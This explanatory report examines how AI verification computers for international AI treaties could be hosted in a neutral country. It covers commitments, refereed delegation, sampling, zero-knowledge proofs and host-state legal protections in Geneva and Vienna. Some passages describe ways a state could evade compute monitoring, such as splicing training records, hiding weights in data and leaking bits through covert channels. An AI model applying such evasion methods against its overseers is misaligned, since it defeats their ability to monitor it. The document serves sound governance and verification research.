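# Hosting AI verification computers in a neutral country: legal status, seizure and host-state pressure

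## What would the hosted computer do, and what needs protecting?

AI verification means checking what a state or company says about its AI systems in a way that a distrustful outsider can accept. The idea comes from arms control. Suppose two rival powers agreed to limit AI, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model, or by barring the release of any model that had not passed certain safety tests. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over the models and data that contain the evidence. One proposal is to have a computer that neither rival controls do the checking, and to host it in a neutral third country. This has not yet been done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed more than twenty ways of checking compliance and concluded that engineers have yet to build or stress-test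 many of the technologies involved.

Baker and colleagues call the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms they took from computer security. The Prover is the state or company whose AI computations are in question. The Verifier is the state or body that wants proof that the Prover's claims are true. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the Prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the Verifier is equally well organised and wants to use the inspection to steal the Prover's secrets.

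Many of the claims worth checking concern training. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. At each training step, the computer measures how badly the model does on a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly so that it does a little better. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A Prover might claim that a given model came from a particular training run that used specified data and code and no more than a stated number of steps. Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, raises much the same questions.

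### Why neither side accepts the other's machine

The parties could settle most disputes by running the computation again and comparing the results, if they could agree on a computer to use. The Prover could rig its own machine to show a matching result. If they used the Verifier's machine, the Prover would have to load its weights, code and data onto equipment that a rival built, and could not know where else they were sent.

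Taking the chips apart does little to reveal tampering. Cankaya describes how researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical impurities in its silicon during manufacture, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. The change is nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of newer methods for checking chip design and manufacture, which found none sufficient on its own against a highly capable state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends that several countries audit the hardware and software together for hidden backdoors.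 That seems sensible, though it is hard to see how an audit would find changes that barely show under an electron microscope.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a judge altogether. Such a proof is a short piece of mathematics, attached to a result, that lets anyone check that the computation ran as described without seeing the private data. Proofs of training are still slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single step of fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proofs of inference look closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens, or word fragments, a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one chip. If proofs of training become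 practical too, the case for a hosted computer will be much weaker. For now, somebody has to recompute part of the work, and much of the design effort goes into keeping that part small.

### Commitments

Both machines discussed below depend on a cryptographic technique called a commitment. The Prover runs a file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, and sends the Verifier only the fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the contents of a large file, but altering a single digit of the file changes it completely, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. When the Prover produces the file months later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint, and a mismatch shows that the file is not the original. The Prover can also open a commitment at chosen places,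 showing one part of the data and proving that it belongs to the whole.

A commitment doesn't prove that a record is true. A Prover could invent a training record, commit to it and keep it unaltered for years. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, therefore treats tampering and honesty as separate questions. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the stored data since the commitment. To find out whether the Prover did the work honestly, someone has to rerun part of it.

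### The small referee

When two parties run the same long computation and report different results, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating all of it. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a way to do this for customers of cloud computing, called refereed delegation. The customer gives the same job to several servers and is certain to identify the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If the servers disagree, the customer acts as referee, narrowing the dispute to one small step and recomputing only that step.

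Take a training run of 1,048,576 steps, which is 2 multiplied by itself twenty times. Both parties committed to the state of the model after every step. They agree on the starting point and disagree about the end, so somewhere between the two there must be a step at which they part company. The referee asks each for its fingerprint at the halfway mark. If the two match, the parting comes later; if they differ, it comes earlier. Either way half the run drops out. Here is how the search goes if one party falsified step 700,000:

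| Question | Fingerprints compared after step | Result | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | match | 1 |

After twenty halvings, the parties agree on the state after step 699,999 and disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee takes the agreed state, checks it against its fingerprint, performs that one step and compares the result with each party's version. A run twice as long would require one more question. A dishonest party can't escape by giving false fingerprints during the search, because the disputed stretch always begins with a state the parties agree on and ends with one they disagree on. False fingerprints can affect where the search ends, but it always ends at a step that somebody got wrong.

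Even one training step of a modern AI model takes a lot of computation. A checkpoint can be many gigabytes, and performing the step takes more memory than the checkpoint itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second stage. A training step is a long chain of elementary operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, and the parties commit to the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee finds the first operation at which the two records differ, and often doesn't need to calculate anything after that. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, a short cryptographic proof shows which version belongs to the agreed checkpoint. The referee performs the operation itself only if both parties name the same operation and inputs but report different outputs,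 and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues also replaced halving with a split into more segments per round, because sending a few dozen fingerprints at once is quicker than going back and forth twenty times. With 32 segments per round, the run of 1,048,576 steps needs four rounds. The parties save only occasional checkpoints and re-run the disputed stretch to fill in the rest. With twenty checkpoints per round, the re-running amounts to less than 6% of the original work.

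Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Different chips add in different orders, so two honest runs can produce different fingerprints and look like a dispute. Arun and colleagues force every chip to add in the same order, which made training a one-billion-weight model about two-thirds slower on one common Nvidia chip. *TAO* (2025) instead describes a protocol that accepts any difference below a set tolerance.

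These demonstrations are small. Arun and colleagues worked with models of up to eight billion weights, on one graphics processor at a time, and left the coordination of many processors to later work. The runs that matter for an international agreement use thousands of chips for months. The gap may be closing. Cankaya and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in 2026 published software that gives exactly repeatable results in a large production model, apparently with little loss of speed.

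For arms control, the bigger difficulty is finding the second party. Refereed delegation assumes that at least two parties ran the same job and that one of them was honest. If both lie, Verde's referee accepts a wrong answer. A cloud customer can hire two suppliers, but a state that wants to check its rival's training run has not performed that run, has no copy of the data, and would need as much computing power as the rival used. The small referee can therefore settle a dispute only after a much larger machine that the Verifier relies on has repeated part of the work and got a different result.

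### The larger cluster

Repeating part of a training run works because a few steps from a committed checkpoint, on a committed sequence of data, give the same result every time, apart from rounding. Whole runs are harder to compare. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, explains that two runs that start from different random weights produce different models, both valid, even if they follow exactly the same procedure.

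The Prover commits to checkpoints and data during training. The Verifier picks segments at random only afterwards, because a Prover who knew the choice in advance could do honest work only on those segments. For each chosen segment, the Prover loads the starting checkpoint, the data and the code into the cluster. The Prover usually loads the optimizer state too, which some training methods need to resume from the middle (*OVIG*, 2026). The cluster re-runs the segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

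How many segments are enough? If a fraction p of the Prover's records is false, one random challenge misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p, and k independent challenges all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges will detect misreporting of 0.1% with about 96% probability. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a billion records as for a million. Smaller amounts of misreporting take more challenges to detect. Reaching the same 96% takes about 320 challenges for misreporting of 1% and about 32,000 for 0.01%.

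Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but likely to miss a rare false step that matters. A single false step in the run of 1,048,576 would escape 3,200 random challenges about 997 times in 1,000. Baker and colleagues discuss one such attack, "gluing", in which the Prover splices together records of different runs and presents them as one, so that only the joins are false. They favour running a low-compute test on every segment, such as checking for abrupt jumps in the weights, in addition to the compute-intensive re-runs of a few. They also worry about training code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, because a re-run would reproduce the same result. So the cluster has to examine the code and data too, which complicates its software.

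Cankaya counters that a state cheating inside an agreement wants to stay inside it, so it has to remain hidden every time, while the Verifier needs to catch it only once. A fairly modest chance of detection each month may therefore be enough to deter cheating.

The same cluster could also test whole models, for instance to check whether a finished model would help someone build a weapon. This would require loading the model's complete weights and the Verifier's test questions, which the Verifier may want to keep secret so that the Prover can't prepare the model for them. A machine that both rivals trust with such material is hard to obtain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

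### How the two machines differ

| | Small referee | Larger cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recomputes one disputed operation | Re-runs sampled segments, tests whole models |
| Hardware | Probably an ordinary computer | AI chips, perhaps as little as three racks in Cankaya's design |
| What goes in | Fingerprints, the model's structure, some tens of megabytes of numbers | Full checkpoints, training data, code, possibly users' data and the Verifier's tests |
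| Depends on | A second party that honestly ran the same work | Random choice of segments after the Prover has committed |
| Pace | Occasional disputes, each lasting days | Steady work, with urgent cases before a model's release |

The difference in the secrets held is larger than the table suggests. For an eight-billion-weight model at the precision Arun and colleagues used, the weights and optimizer state take up nearly 100 gigabytes, and a trillion-weight model would need about 12 terabytes. Anyone who copied that data would have the model. A few tens of megabytes from the middle of one training step would be worth far less to a thief. However, Verde's referee also has access to the starting weights and the training data. A version that held only commitments to them looks feasible, since the protocol already settles disputes over inputs with short proofs, but someone would have to build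 it.

The referee's own calculation takes moments. The delay comes from the parties, who must re-run the disputed stretch. If that is about 5% of the original work, re-running it takes about five days for a hundred-day run on the same hardware. Putting the referee on another continent, or waiting a few hours for its reply, would therefore add little to the total time.

The larger cluster has a less regular timetable. The commitments do not expire, so the Verifier can ask about last year's training at any time while the Prover still has the underlying data. But one of the rules Cankaya imagines would require approval before any model goes into use, so each day of delay would keep an expensive finished model out of use. Cankaya also expects verification to screen millions of pieces of work daily, even with sparse sampling, so the cluster could not close for a month without consequences.

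### What needs protecting

The first thing to protect is the hardware, because a break in custody destroys trust in it. Suppose the police removed a server and returned it the next day, apparently untouched. If no inspection can rule out sabotage in a chip, neither rival could rely on that server again and the operators would have to replace it, so a brief seizure would do nearly as much harm as a permanent one.

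The secrets inside the larger cluster also need protecting. They are among the most valuable things the Prover owns, and almost no leakage is tolerable. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, because equipment under the Verifier's control works directly on the Prover's weights and data. A malicious device could leak one bit by deliberately returning a wrong result. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the Prover controls everything that leaves the room, including radio waves and anything people carry in their pockets.

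The result's integrity also needs protecting, because a machine can keep every secret and still give a false verdict. Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of equipment, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All of them work on the same inputs, and they release nothing unless they agree. The small referee's verdict is easier to check than the larger cluster's, because a second referee elsewhere could repeat its small calculation from the same inputs. Nobody can check the larger cluster's verdict without access to the secrets.

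The last thing to protect is continued operation, which requires electricity, cooling, a network connection, spare parts and staff who can get into the building. An interruption is easy to notice, which corruption may not be. But a few weeks offline might suit a Prover who wanted to train something unobserved, and it could be impossible to show that anyone caused the outage. A deliberate failure is easy to deny when accidental ones are so common. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day without any sabotage.

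### The legal vocabulary

Cryptography and guards deal mainly with the two rivals. Hosting the computer abroad involves a third government, the host state. The facility would be a neutral data centre, meaning one under neutral institutional control that both Prover and Verifier inspect and monitor. But the host state controls the police, the courts and the power grid. The host agreement, the treaty that sets out the facility's legal status, records what the host promises not to do with them. Lawyers call this treaty a headquarters agreement when it concerns the seat of an international organisation.

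Inviolability is one of three protections common in such treaties. It means that the host's officials may not enter the premises or touch the archives without the institution's consent, even with a valid search warrant. A careful treaty would specify whether a server full of encrypted weights counts as an archive.

Immunity from jurisdiction means nobody can sue or prosecute the institution in the host's courts. If the data centre failed to pay the company that installed its cooling, the company could not sue it there and would have to rely on arbitration or diplomacy.

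Immunity from execution protects an institution's property from being seized to enforce a judgment. It may be the most important immunity for a verification computer, because of the harm even a short seizure would do. If the institution agreed to let the cooling company sue, and the company won, bailiffs still could not take the servers, freeze the bank account or auction the building. By long-standing practice, waiving immunity from jurisdiction does not waive immunity from execution, which requires separate and explicit consent.

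## Does the computer need to stand in a third country?

A host agreement is worth negotiating only if there is a good reason to put the computer abroad. That reason is weak for the small referee, which works on a few tens of megabytes from the middle of one training step. A Prover willing to show this data to its rival could let the Verifier do the calculation itself. Otherwise, the Prover could send the data to referees in three or four countries and compare the answers. A third country is harder to rule out for the larger cluster, which holds complete models and perhaps the Verifier's secret tests.

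### The neutral data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, set out a scheme that puts this cluster on neutral ground. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in July 2025. The scheme uses two data centres, one on the Prover's territory and one in a neutral country. Inspectors from both sides check the hardware in each building and monitor it from then on. Each building also has a "digital perimeter", a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. The check then goes like this:

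1. The Prover trains or runs its models in its own centre and keeps the full records. Equipment in the building turns those records into a stream of commitments as the work goes on, and both sides keep the commitments.
2. Later, the Prover sends the records to the neutral centre in encrypted form. The computer there decrypts them and checks them against the commitments.
3. The Verifier loads its tests, whose contents it can keep secret from the Prover.
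4. The computer runs the tests on the records and gives both sides the result.
5. The centre deletes the Prover's data, in a way that the Prover can check.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments in the first step. The first is confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer. It hides data even from the machine's operator and lets the chip issue a signed statement of what code it ran. The second is to attach equipment to the network cables that fingerprints everything passing through them. This avoids relying on the AI chips, but nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be at scale. The neutral centre needs confidential computing in either case, because it has to keep two rivals' secrets on one machine.

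In one variant of the scheme, every new model would have to pass a check at the neutral centre. The Prover's hardware would lock each finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the Verifier would hand over its key only after the check. The Prover would then have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, because a large model takes a great deal of money and chip time to train. If the agreement collapsed during a dispute, the Prover would presumably have to train the model again. This arrangement comes close to giving a rival a veto over one's own products, and it is hard to imagine either power accepting it early on.

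The scheme can check only what software can check. It also works poorly for models that browse the internet or use other outside tools, because data can enter and leave by those routes. Harack and colleagues call the resulting problems potentially unresolvable, and much current AI work involves such models.

Harack and colleagues consider sending human assessors into the neutral centre to examine the evidence in ambiguous cases. Because the assessors' memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, they might have to accept restrictions on their later work or, at the extreme, live in isolation for years. They would report only a yes or no for each case, possibly by raising a flag that both sides could see from well outside the building. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most situations, but would keep it as an option for a dispute that might otherwise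 end the agreement.

### Why neutral ground?

A state trusts hardware on its own soil more than hardware elsewhere, because the host state decides which people and equipment reach the building, can listen for signals coming out of it, and can take it by force. Rivals that distrust each other's machines therefore also distrust each other's territory.

One side may have more to fear than the other. For example, a Prover that submits a secret military model for a routine check has far more to lose than a Verifier whose tests are generic. But if the model and the tests are both sensitive, moving the centre towards one side alarms the other about as much as it reassures the first. The host is also left with the hardware when an agreement ends. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines.

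They want the site to be neutral in two ways. Prover and Verifier would jointly control the building, so that in normal operation nothing went in or out unless both agreed, and the host country would not be strongly aligned with either. They say only that hosting in a neutral state "might be one of the best overall options". They expect the role to give the host little power, and suggest that using several sites in different countries would reduce that power further. Several sites would also allow a second opinion on a contested result.

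A more ambitious version would move ordinary AI work to neutral territory along with the checking. Models trained there could be verified in the same building, so their data would never have to leave it. Keeping chips there would also give each state a reason to stay in the agreement, because leaving would mean losing them. As confidence grew, the rivals could raise the share of their computing power held abroad in step with each other. Such a site would be much more valuable to its host than a few racks of verification equipment.

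### What remains unsolved

Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly start at once, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. When they wrote, nobody believed that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and they expected reaching that standard to take years of intense work. Joint inspection makes the data centre harder to secure, because attackers might get in through any channel that carries evidence out.

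Cutting the centre off from all outside networks would help, but it would also cut off the cameras and sensors that guard the building. It is unclear how either side could then tell from a distance that its rival hadn't tampered with them. Someone with physical access to the hardware may also be able to defeat confidential computing altogether.

A neutral host country can ease distrust of the computer's location, but not of its hardware. The chips have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a count by the chipmaker Intel of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features that Intel and its competitor AMD build into processors for purposes like this one. The chip that Harack and colleagues give as their example of confidential computing comes from Nvidia, an American company, so a Chinese Prover would be loading its weights onto American-designed hardware wherever the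 computer stood.

The neutral data centre is crucial to several of their verification schemes, and they describe developing one, or discovering that it can't be done, as a major crux for the whole field.

### A room inside a room

The "trusted cluster" of Baker and colleagues deals with the chip problem by giving each side control of a separate part. The Verifier's staff run an inner room of computers that the Verifier bought from suppliers it trusts. An outer room, lined with metal if necessary, surrounds it. There, the Prover's guards control everything that leaves and check that the screens show only what they should. The Prover also limits how much information comes out. If it knows which tests the Verifier plans to run, it can check the content of the output as well as the amount. An operator might still take a bribe, but the Prover already faces that risk in its own data centres.

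The two sides don't need to trust the same chip, because the Verifier relies on its own machines for a correct answer and the Prover relies on the walls for secrecy. However, the Verifier may want the same model of chip that the Prover used, in order to repeat the work exactly, and that chip could contain a backdoor. As a cross-check, the Prover could convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware. Imitating the Prover's chip in software would be safer still, but one expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times, which rules it out except for very small samples.

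Baker and colleagues describe a cluster located away from the Prover's data centre but do not specify a country. The nested rooms work much the same way anywhere, as long as both sides' guards stay at their posts. The country matters when one side's guards are forced out. On the Verifier's territory, the police could remove the Prover's guards and open the cage. On the Prover's territory, the police could seize the inner room, with the Verifier's chips and tests inside. In a third country, the local police answer to neither side, which is valuable mainly in a crisis.

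Neutral staff are another possibility. A Prover may find it easier to believe that a third-party Verifier isn't there to steal, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which would provide some neutrality without a site in a neutral country.

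Scher and Thiergart define a "mutually trusted data center" as one that all parties are confident will not leak sensitive information about the work it repeats. The Prover would keep a detailed register of its training runs, encrypted everywhere except inside that data center. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the partial re-running of training, which depends on having such a data center, as of medium feasibility and estimated that it would need one to five years. They also say that mechanisms of this type need at least two years of development, and they list mutually trusted data centers among the things on which work must begin early.

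They also point out that inspectors who read the code on a Prover's machines can tell what the machines are doing without technology that takes years of research to develop. However, the inspectors also learn what is in the code.

### Checking inside the Prover's own building

In Cankaya's 2026 design, confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. The checking happens in a sealed room inside the Prover's own data centre. This benefits the Prover because nobody can intercept the data in transit, or store an encrypted copy in the hope of breaking the encryption ten years later.

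Devices on the network cables send fingerprints to the Verifier while the Prover works. To check a random sample, the Verifier sends a request into the sealed room over a one-way optical link, which has a laser at one end and only a receiver at the other. The Prover supplies the matching records, and simple glass splitters copy them to three separately trusted clusters. Each cluster compares the records with the fingerprints, repeats the computation and checks for rule violations. The clusters must agree before any verdict leaves the room, and a disagreement triggers an investigation.

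The verdict has to get out without carrying any other information, so it passes through a device belonging to the Prover that turns the light into an electrical signal and back. This removes any message hidden in the light itself. The device can also forward signals in batches or at random times, so that their timing doesn't leak information. Another splitter returns a copy to the Verifier's machine, which can confirm that the Prover didn't alter the verdict on the way.

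Cankaya also has a solution for the untrustworthy AI chip. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs of the computation but withholds the output that the Prover claimed, then compares the chip's result with that output. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match with an answer it was never given, so it can pass only by doing the calculation.

The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues already requires inspectors and permanent monitoring at the Prover's own data centre, which seriously challenges the case for a neutral site. The commitments would be worthless without these measures, and a neutral site would not replace any of them. If two rivals can secure a building with thousands of AI chips on the Prover's territory, they can probably also secure the verification computer's three racks there.

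Controlling the surroundings would not make cheating easy either. A Prover that attacked the sealed room would have to make both the Verifier's cluster and the third party's produce the same false but plausible result. Switching them off would leave an obvious gap. If the agreement bound both rivals, each would host the other's equipment, so a state that seized its rival's machines could expect to lose its own.

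Cankaya also aims for a system that uses off-the-shelf parts, can be installed in weeks or months, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The system has not been built yet.

Cankaya points out that every extra evaluation room is another place that could leak. The working paper lists the alternative of sharing fewer rooms and transferring data to them securely, but leaves open which transfer method the responsible authorities would accept. It also leaves open how to install and power the equipment safely, and where the Verifier's end of the link should be. One suggestion is to place a representative of the Verifier near the Prover's facility or inside it.

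The site can be chosen separately from the rest of the design, as an earlier proposal shows. Cankaya and colleagues also fingerprint traffic at the Prover's data centre, but they send the challenged records to a separate verification facility and do not cover how that facility would be physically monitored. Negotiators could therefore have the cable devices installed first and settle the location later.

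### Proofs instead of a place

With zero-knowledge proofs, a host country would have nothing to protect, because the Prover would run the computation and produce the proof on its own machines, and none of the Verifier's devices would handle the secrets. Cankaya treats this as a fallback that would replace the sealed room if the technique matures.

Random sampling makes the amount of computation needed for proofs more manageable. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, the 3,200 random challenges needed to detect misreporting of 0.1% would take one chip about 30 days, or a hundred chips about seven hours. Cankaya estimates that verification becomes statistically useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. Proofs may therefore already be practical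 for inference on models of this size, but the largest models are many times bigger, and proofs of training lag well behind.

Some obstacles have little to do with cost. The proofs work on whole numbers, whereas AI chips work on rounded decimals, so the Prover proves a close imitation of the original computation. Reproducing the exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. Standard systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, which a developer may also want to keep secret. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for an older and simpler type of network.

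Secret tests are a bigger obstacle to doing without a site. The Prover has to run the computation that it proves, so it would see the Verifier's questions. The Verifier could withhold each question until the Prover had committed to a model and use it only once, but this would be wasteful if good tests are expensive to make. A proof also shows that a computation took place, but not that no others did, so inspectors would still have to watch the Prover's data centre for unrecorded work.

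Harack and colleagues doubt that zero-knowledge proofs can answer most of the questions an agreement would raise, though they concede that dramatic progress could overturn many of their conclusions.

### How the options compare

| | Neutral data centre | Trusted cluster | Evaluation on the Prover's site | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could steal the Prover's models | The Verifier, the host or an outside hacker | The Verifier's operators, if the outer room fails | The Verifier, through a hidden channel in its equipment | Practically nobody, though the architecture may show |
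| Who could steal the Verifier's tests | The Prover or the host | The Prover, if it breaks into the inner room | The Prover, which controls the surroundings | The Prover, which has to run them |
| Who could falsify the result | Anyone who defeats the shared chips | The Verifier, which runs the machines | Only someone who corrupts all three clusters | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
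| Speed | Data must travel first | Data must travel first | No transfer abroad | Minutes per inference check, longer for training |
| Cost | One very secure building, or a few | One small cluster, or a few | A guarded room at every data centre | Heavy computing, no building |

The trusted cluster's result may convince the Verifier, but other governments would have only the Verifier's word for it, since the Verifier supplied and ran the machines. This is the cluster's weak point, and it matters if the agreement provides for sanctions or has many members. Adding a third party's cluster, as Cankaya does, would largely fix this and would work at any of the sites.

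Sending data to a computer in a third country need not take long. A link of 100 gigabits a second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data centre, would carry the 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model in 16 minutes. If 3,200 challenges each required a different checkpoint, the transfers would take about 36 days over one link and less than four days over ten. Checks on inference require much less data transfer, because the weights are sent only once and the accompanying text is tiny. A site with no network connection would be slower, because couriers would have to bring encrypted drives and, separately, the keys. Harack and colleagues reserve that arrangement for cases that need extreme security and can wait.

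A shared site is cheaper if there are many data centres to cover. Under Cankaya's plan, a state with fifty data centres would need fifty sealed rooms, each with its own guards, and 150 racks at three per room. A single neutral site could replace all those rooms, though both sides would still have to monitor the fifty data centres.

For secrecy, the best location depends on whose secrets matter more. Evaluation on the Prover's site protects models better, but it is a poor way to protect tests that the Verifier wants to reuse. Routine re-runs could therefore plausibly happen at home, with a neutral site used to test whole models when both sides have something to hide and to hear appeals when a result from home is disputed. For most of the daily work, the case for a third country seems to be mainly political rather than technical.

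### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Harack and colleagues describe the sort of state that might be suitable for the neutral site, but they name no candidate country, draft no legal status for the site, and leave the politics of location to others. They also take no position on whether an international institution should run verification. The two engineering papers from 2026 don't answer these questions either, since one would check the data on the Prover's own premises and the other doesn't address the security of the verification building.

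*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), includes a full draft treaty under which verification could begin before anyone had built a neutral data centre. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, and the agreement would support the two powers' own efforts to check compliance.

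*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. The case for a neutral host thus does not include a host agreement, and anyone drafting one would have to start from treaties that states wrote for other institutions.

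## What protection do international bodies in Geneva and Vienna receive?

An agreement to host verification computers could start from the treaties that Switzerland and Austria have signed with the international bodies they host. *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025), a list by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva, ranges from the Universal Postal Union to the Bank for International Settlements, and 28 of the 46 have a full headquarters agreement. A closer parallel to the proposed computer is in Vienna, where a data centre analyses measurements from around the world for signs of nuclear tests.

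### How a body gets its status in Switzerland

An organisation first needs legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court. States usually provide this in a founding treaty. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 1996, for example, established an organisation to carry out the treaty and fixed its seat in Vienna. An organisation that settles in Switzerland then negotiates a headquarters agreement with the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The agreement recognises its legal personality in Switzerland and sets out its immunities.

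Some bodies have legal protection without a founding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has no member states, but Switzerland recognises its international legal personality in a headquarters agreement with the ICRC. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria started in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law. Two years later it obtained privileges like those of an international organisation, according to its announcement, *Headquarters Agreement signed with Swiss Government* (2004).

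Since 2008, a statute has governed which bodies qualify. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), known as the Host State Act, has four general conditions. The body must have its headquarters, a branch or activities in Switzerland. It must be non-profit and internationally useful, it must work in international relations, and its presence must be of special interest to Switzerland. The Act adds conditions for particular kinds of body, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) determines how much each kind can receive. Leaving aside embassies, other missions and conferences, the main kinds are these:

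| Kind of body | Main extra condition | What Switzerland can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation | None | Full set |
| Secretariat or other treaty body | A treaty creates it and gives it tasks in carrying out that treaty | Full set |
| International institution | It resembles an intergovernmental organisation in structure and work, and has international recognition | Full set |
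| International court | A treaty or a resolution of an international body creates it | Full set |
| Arbitration tribunal | A treaty clause or an agreement between the parties creates it, and they show a particular need to meet in Switzerland | Full set |
| Independent commission | It has a temporary mandate and broad international support | Full set while the mandate lasts |
| Quasi-governmental organisation | Most of its members are states or public bodies | Inviolable archives, tax exemptions, free movement of funds |
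| Other international body | It plays a key role and has wide recognition (exceptional cases only) | Up to the full set, case by case |
| International non-governmental organisation | It is a Swiss association or foundation active in several states | No immunities, though it may get subsidies |

The full set of protections includes inviolable premises, property and archives; immunity from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments; exemption from taxes and customs duties; and freedom of communication. Staff can also get immunities and exemption from Swiss immigration rules.

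A verification computer would fit most easily as a treaty body. The Act sets no minimum number of member states, so a treaty between two rivals would apparently be enough. Arms control offers a precedent in the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. The secretariat got its headquarters agreement with Switzerland in June 2016, according to *Federal Council concludes headquarters agreement and administrative arrangement with Secretariat* (2016). A verification computer might instead qualify as an arbitration tribunal, since its job is to settle disputes.

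A company that ran the computer for profit would not meet the general conditions. A foundation set up by AI developers would probably count as a non-governmental organisation and get no immunities, unless the Federal Council made an exception. It made one in 2018, when it granted special status to the Medicines Patent Pool, a public health body, because of the importance of its work, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council concludes privileges and immunities agreement with Medicines Patent Pool* (2018).

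Special status can be much weaker than a full headquarters agreement. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, signed an agreement in 2015 that protects its archives and "data carriers" and exempts it from most taxes. The agreement does not make the premises inviolable or give the Centre immunity from lawsuits. Police with a warrant could apparently enter the server room as long as they left the disks alone, and for a verification computer such a visit would do as much harm as a seizure.

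### A Geneva agreement, clause by clause

The Global Fund's agreement with Switzerland, signed on 13 December 2004, provides a full set of protections in 32 articles. Article 3 makes the Fund's buildings and grounds inviolable, whoever owns them, and no Swiss official may enter without the express consent of the executive director or an authorised representative. The article also covers parts of buildings, so a locked room in a commercial data centre could presumably qualify. The weakness is that one person's consent is enough to let officials in. That is reasonable for a health fund, but two rivals would be unlikely to leave the decision to a single director who might be bribed or threatened.

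Article 4 makes the archives inviolable wherever they are, together with all documents and "data storage media" that the Fund owns or possesses.

Under Article 5, the Fund is immune from lawsuits and from the enforcement of judgments, with five exceptions. The director can waive the immunity in a particular case. Someone injured by one of the Fund's vehicles can sue for damages. A court can seize part of an official's salary before the Fund pays it. Anyone the Fund sues can bring a directly related counterclaim. And Switzerland can enforce an arbitration award it has won against the Fund.

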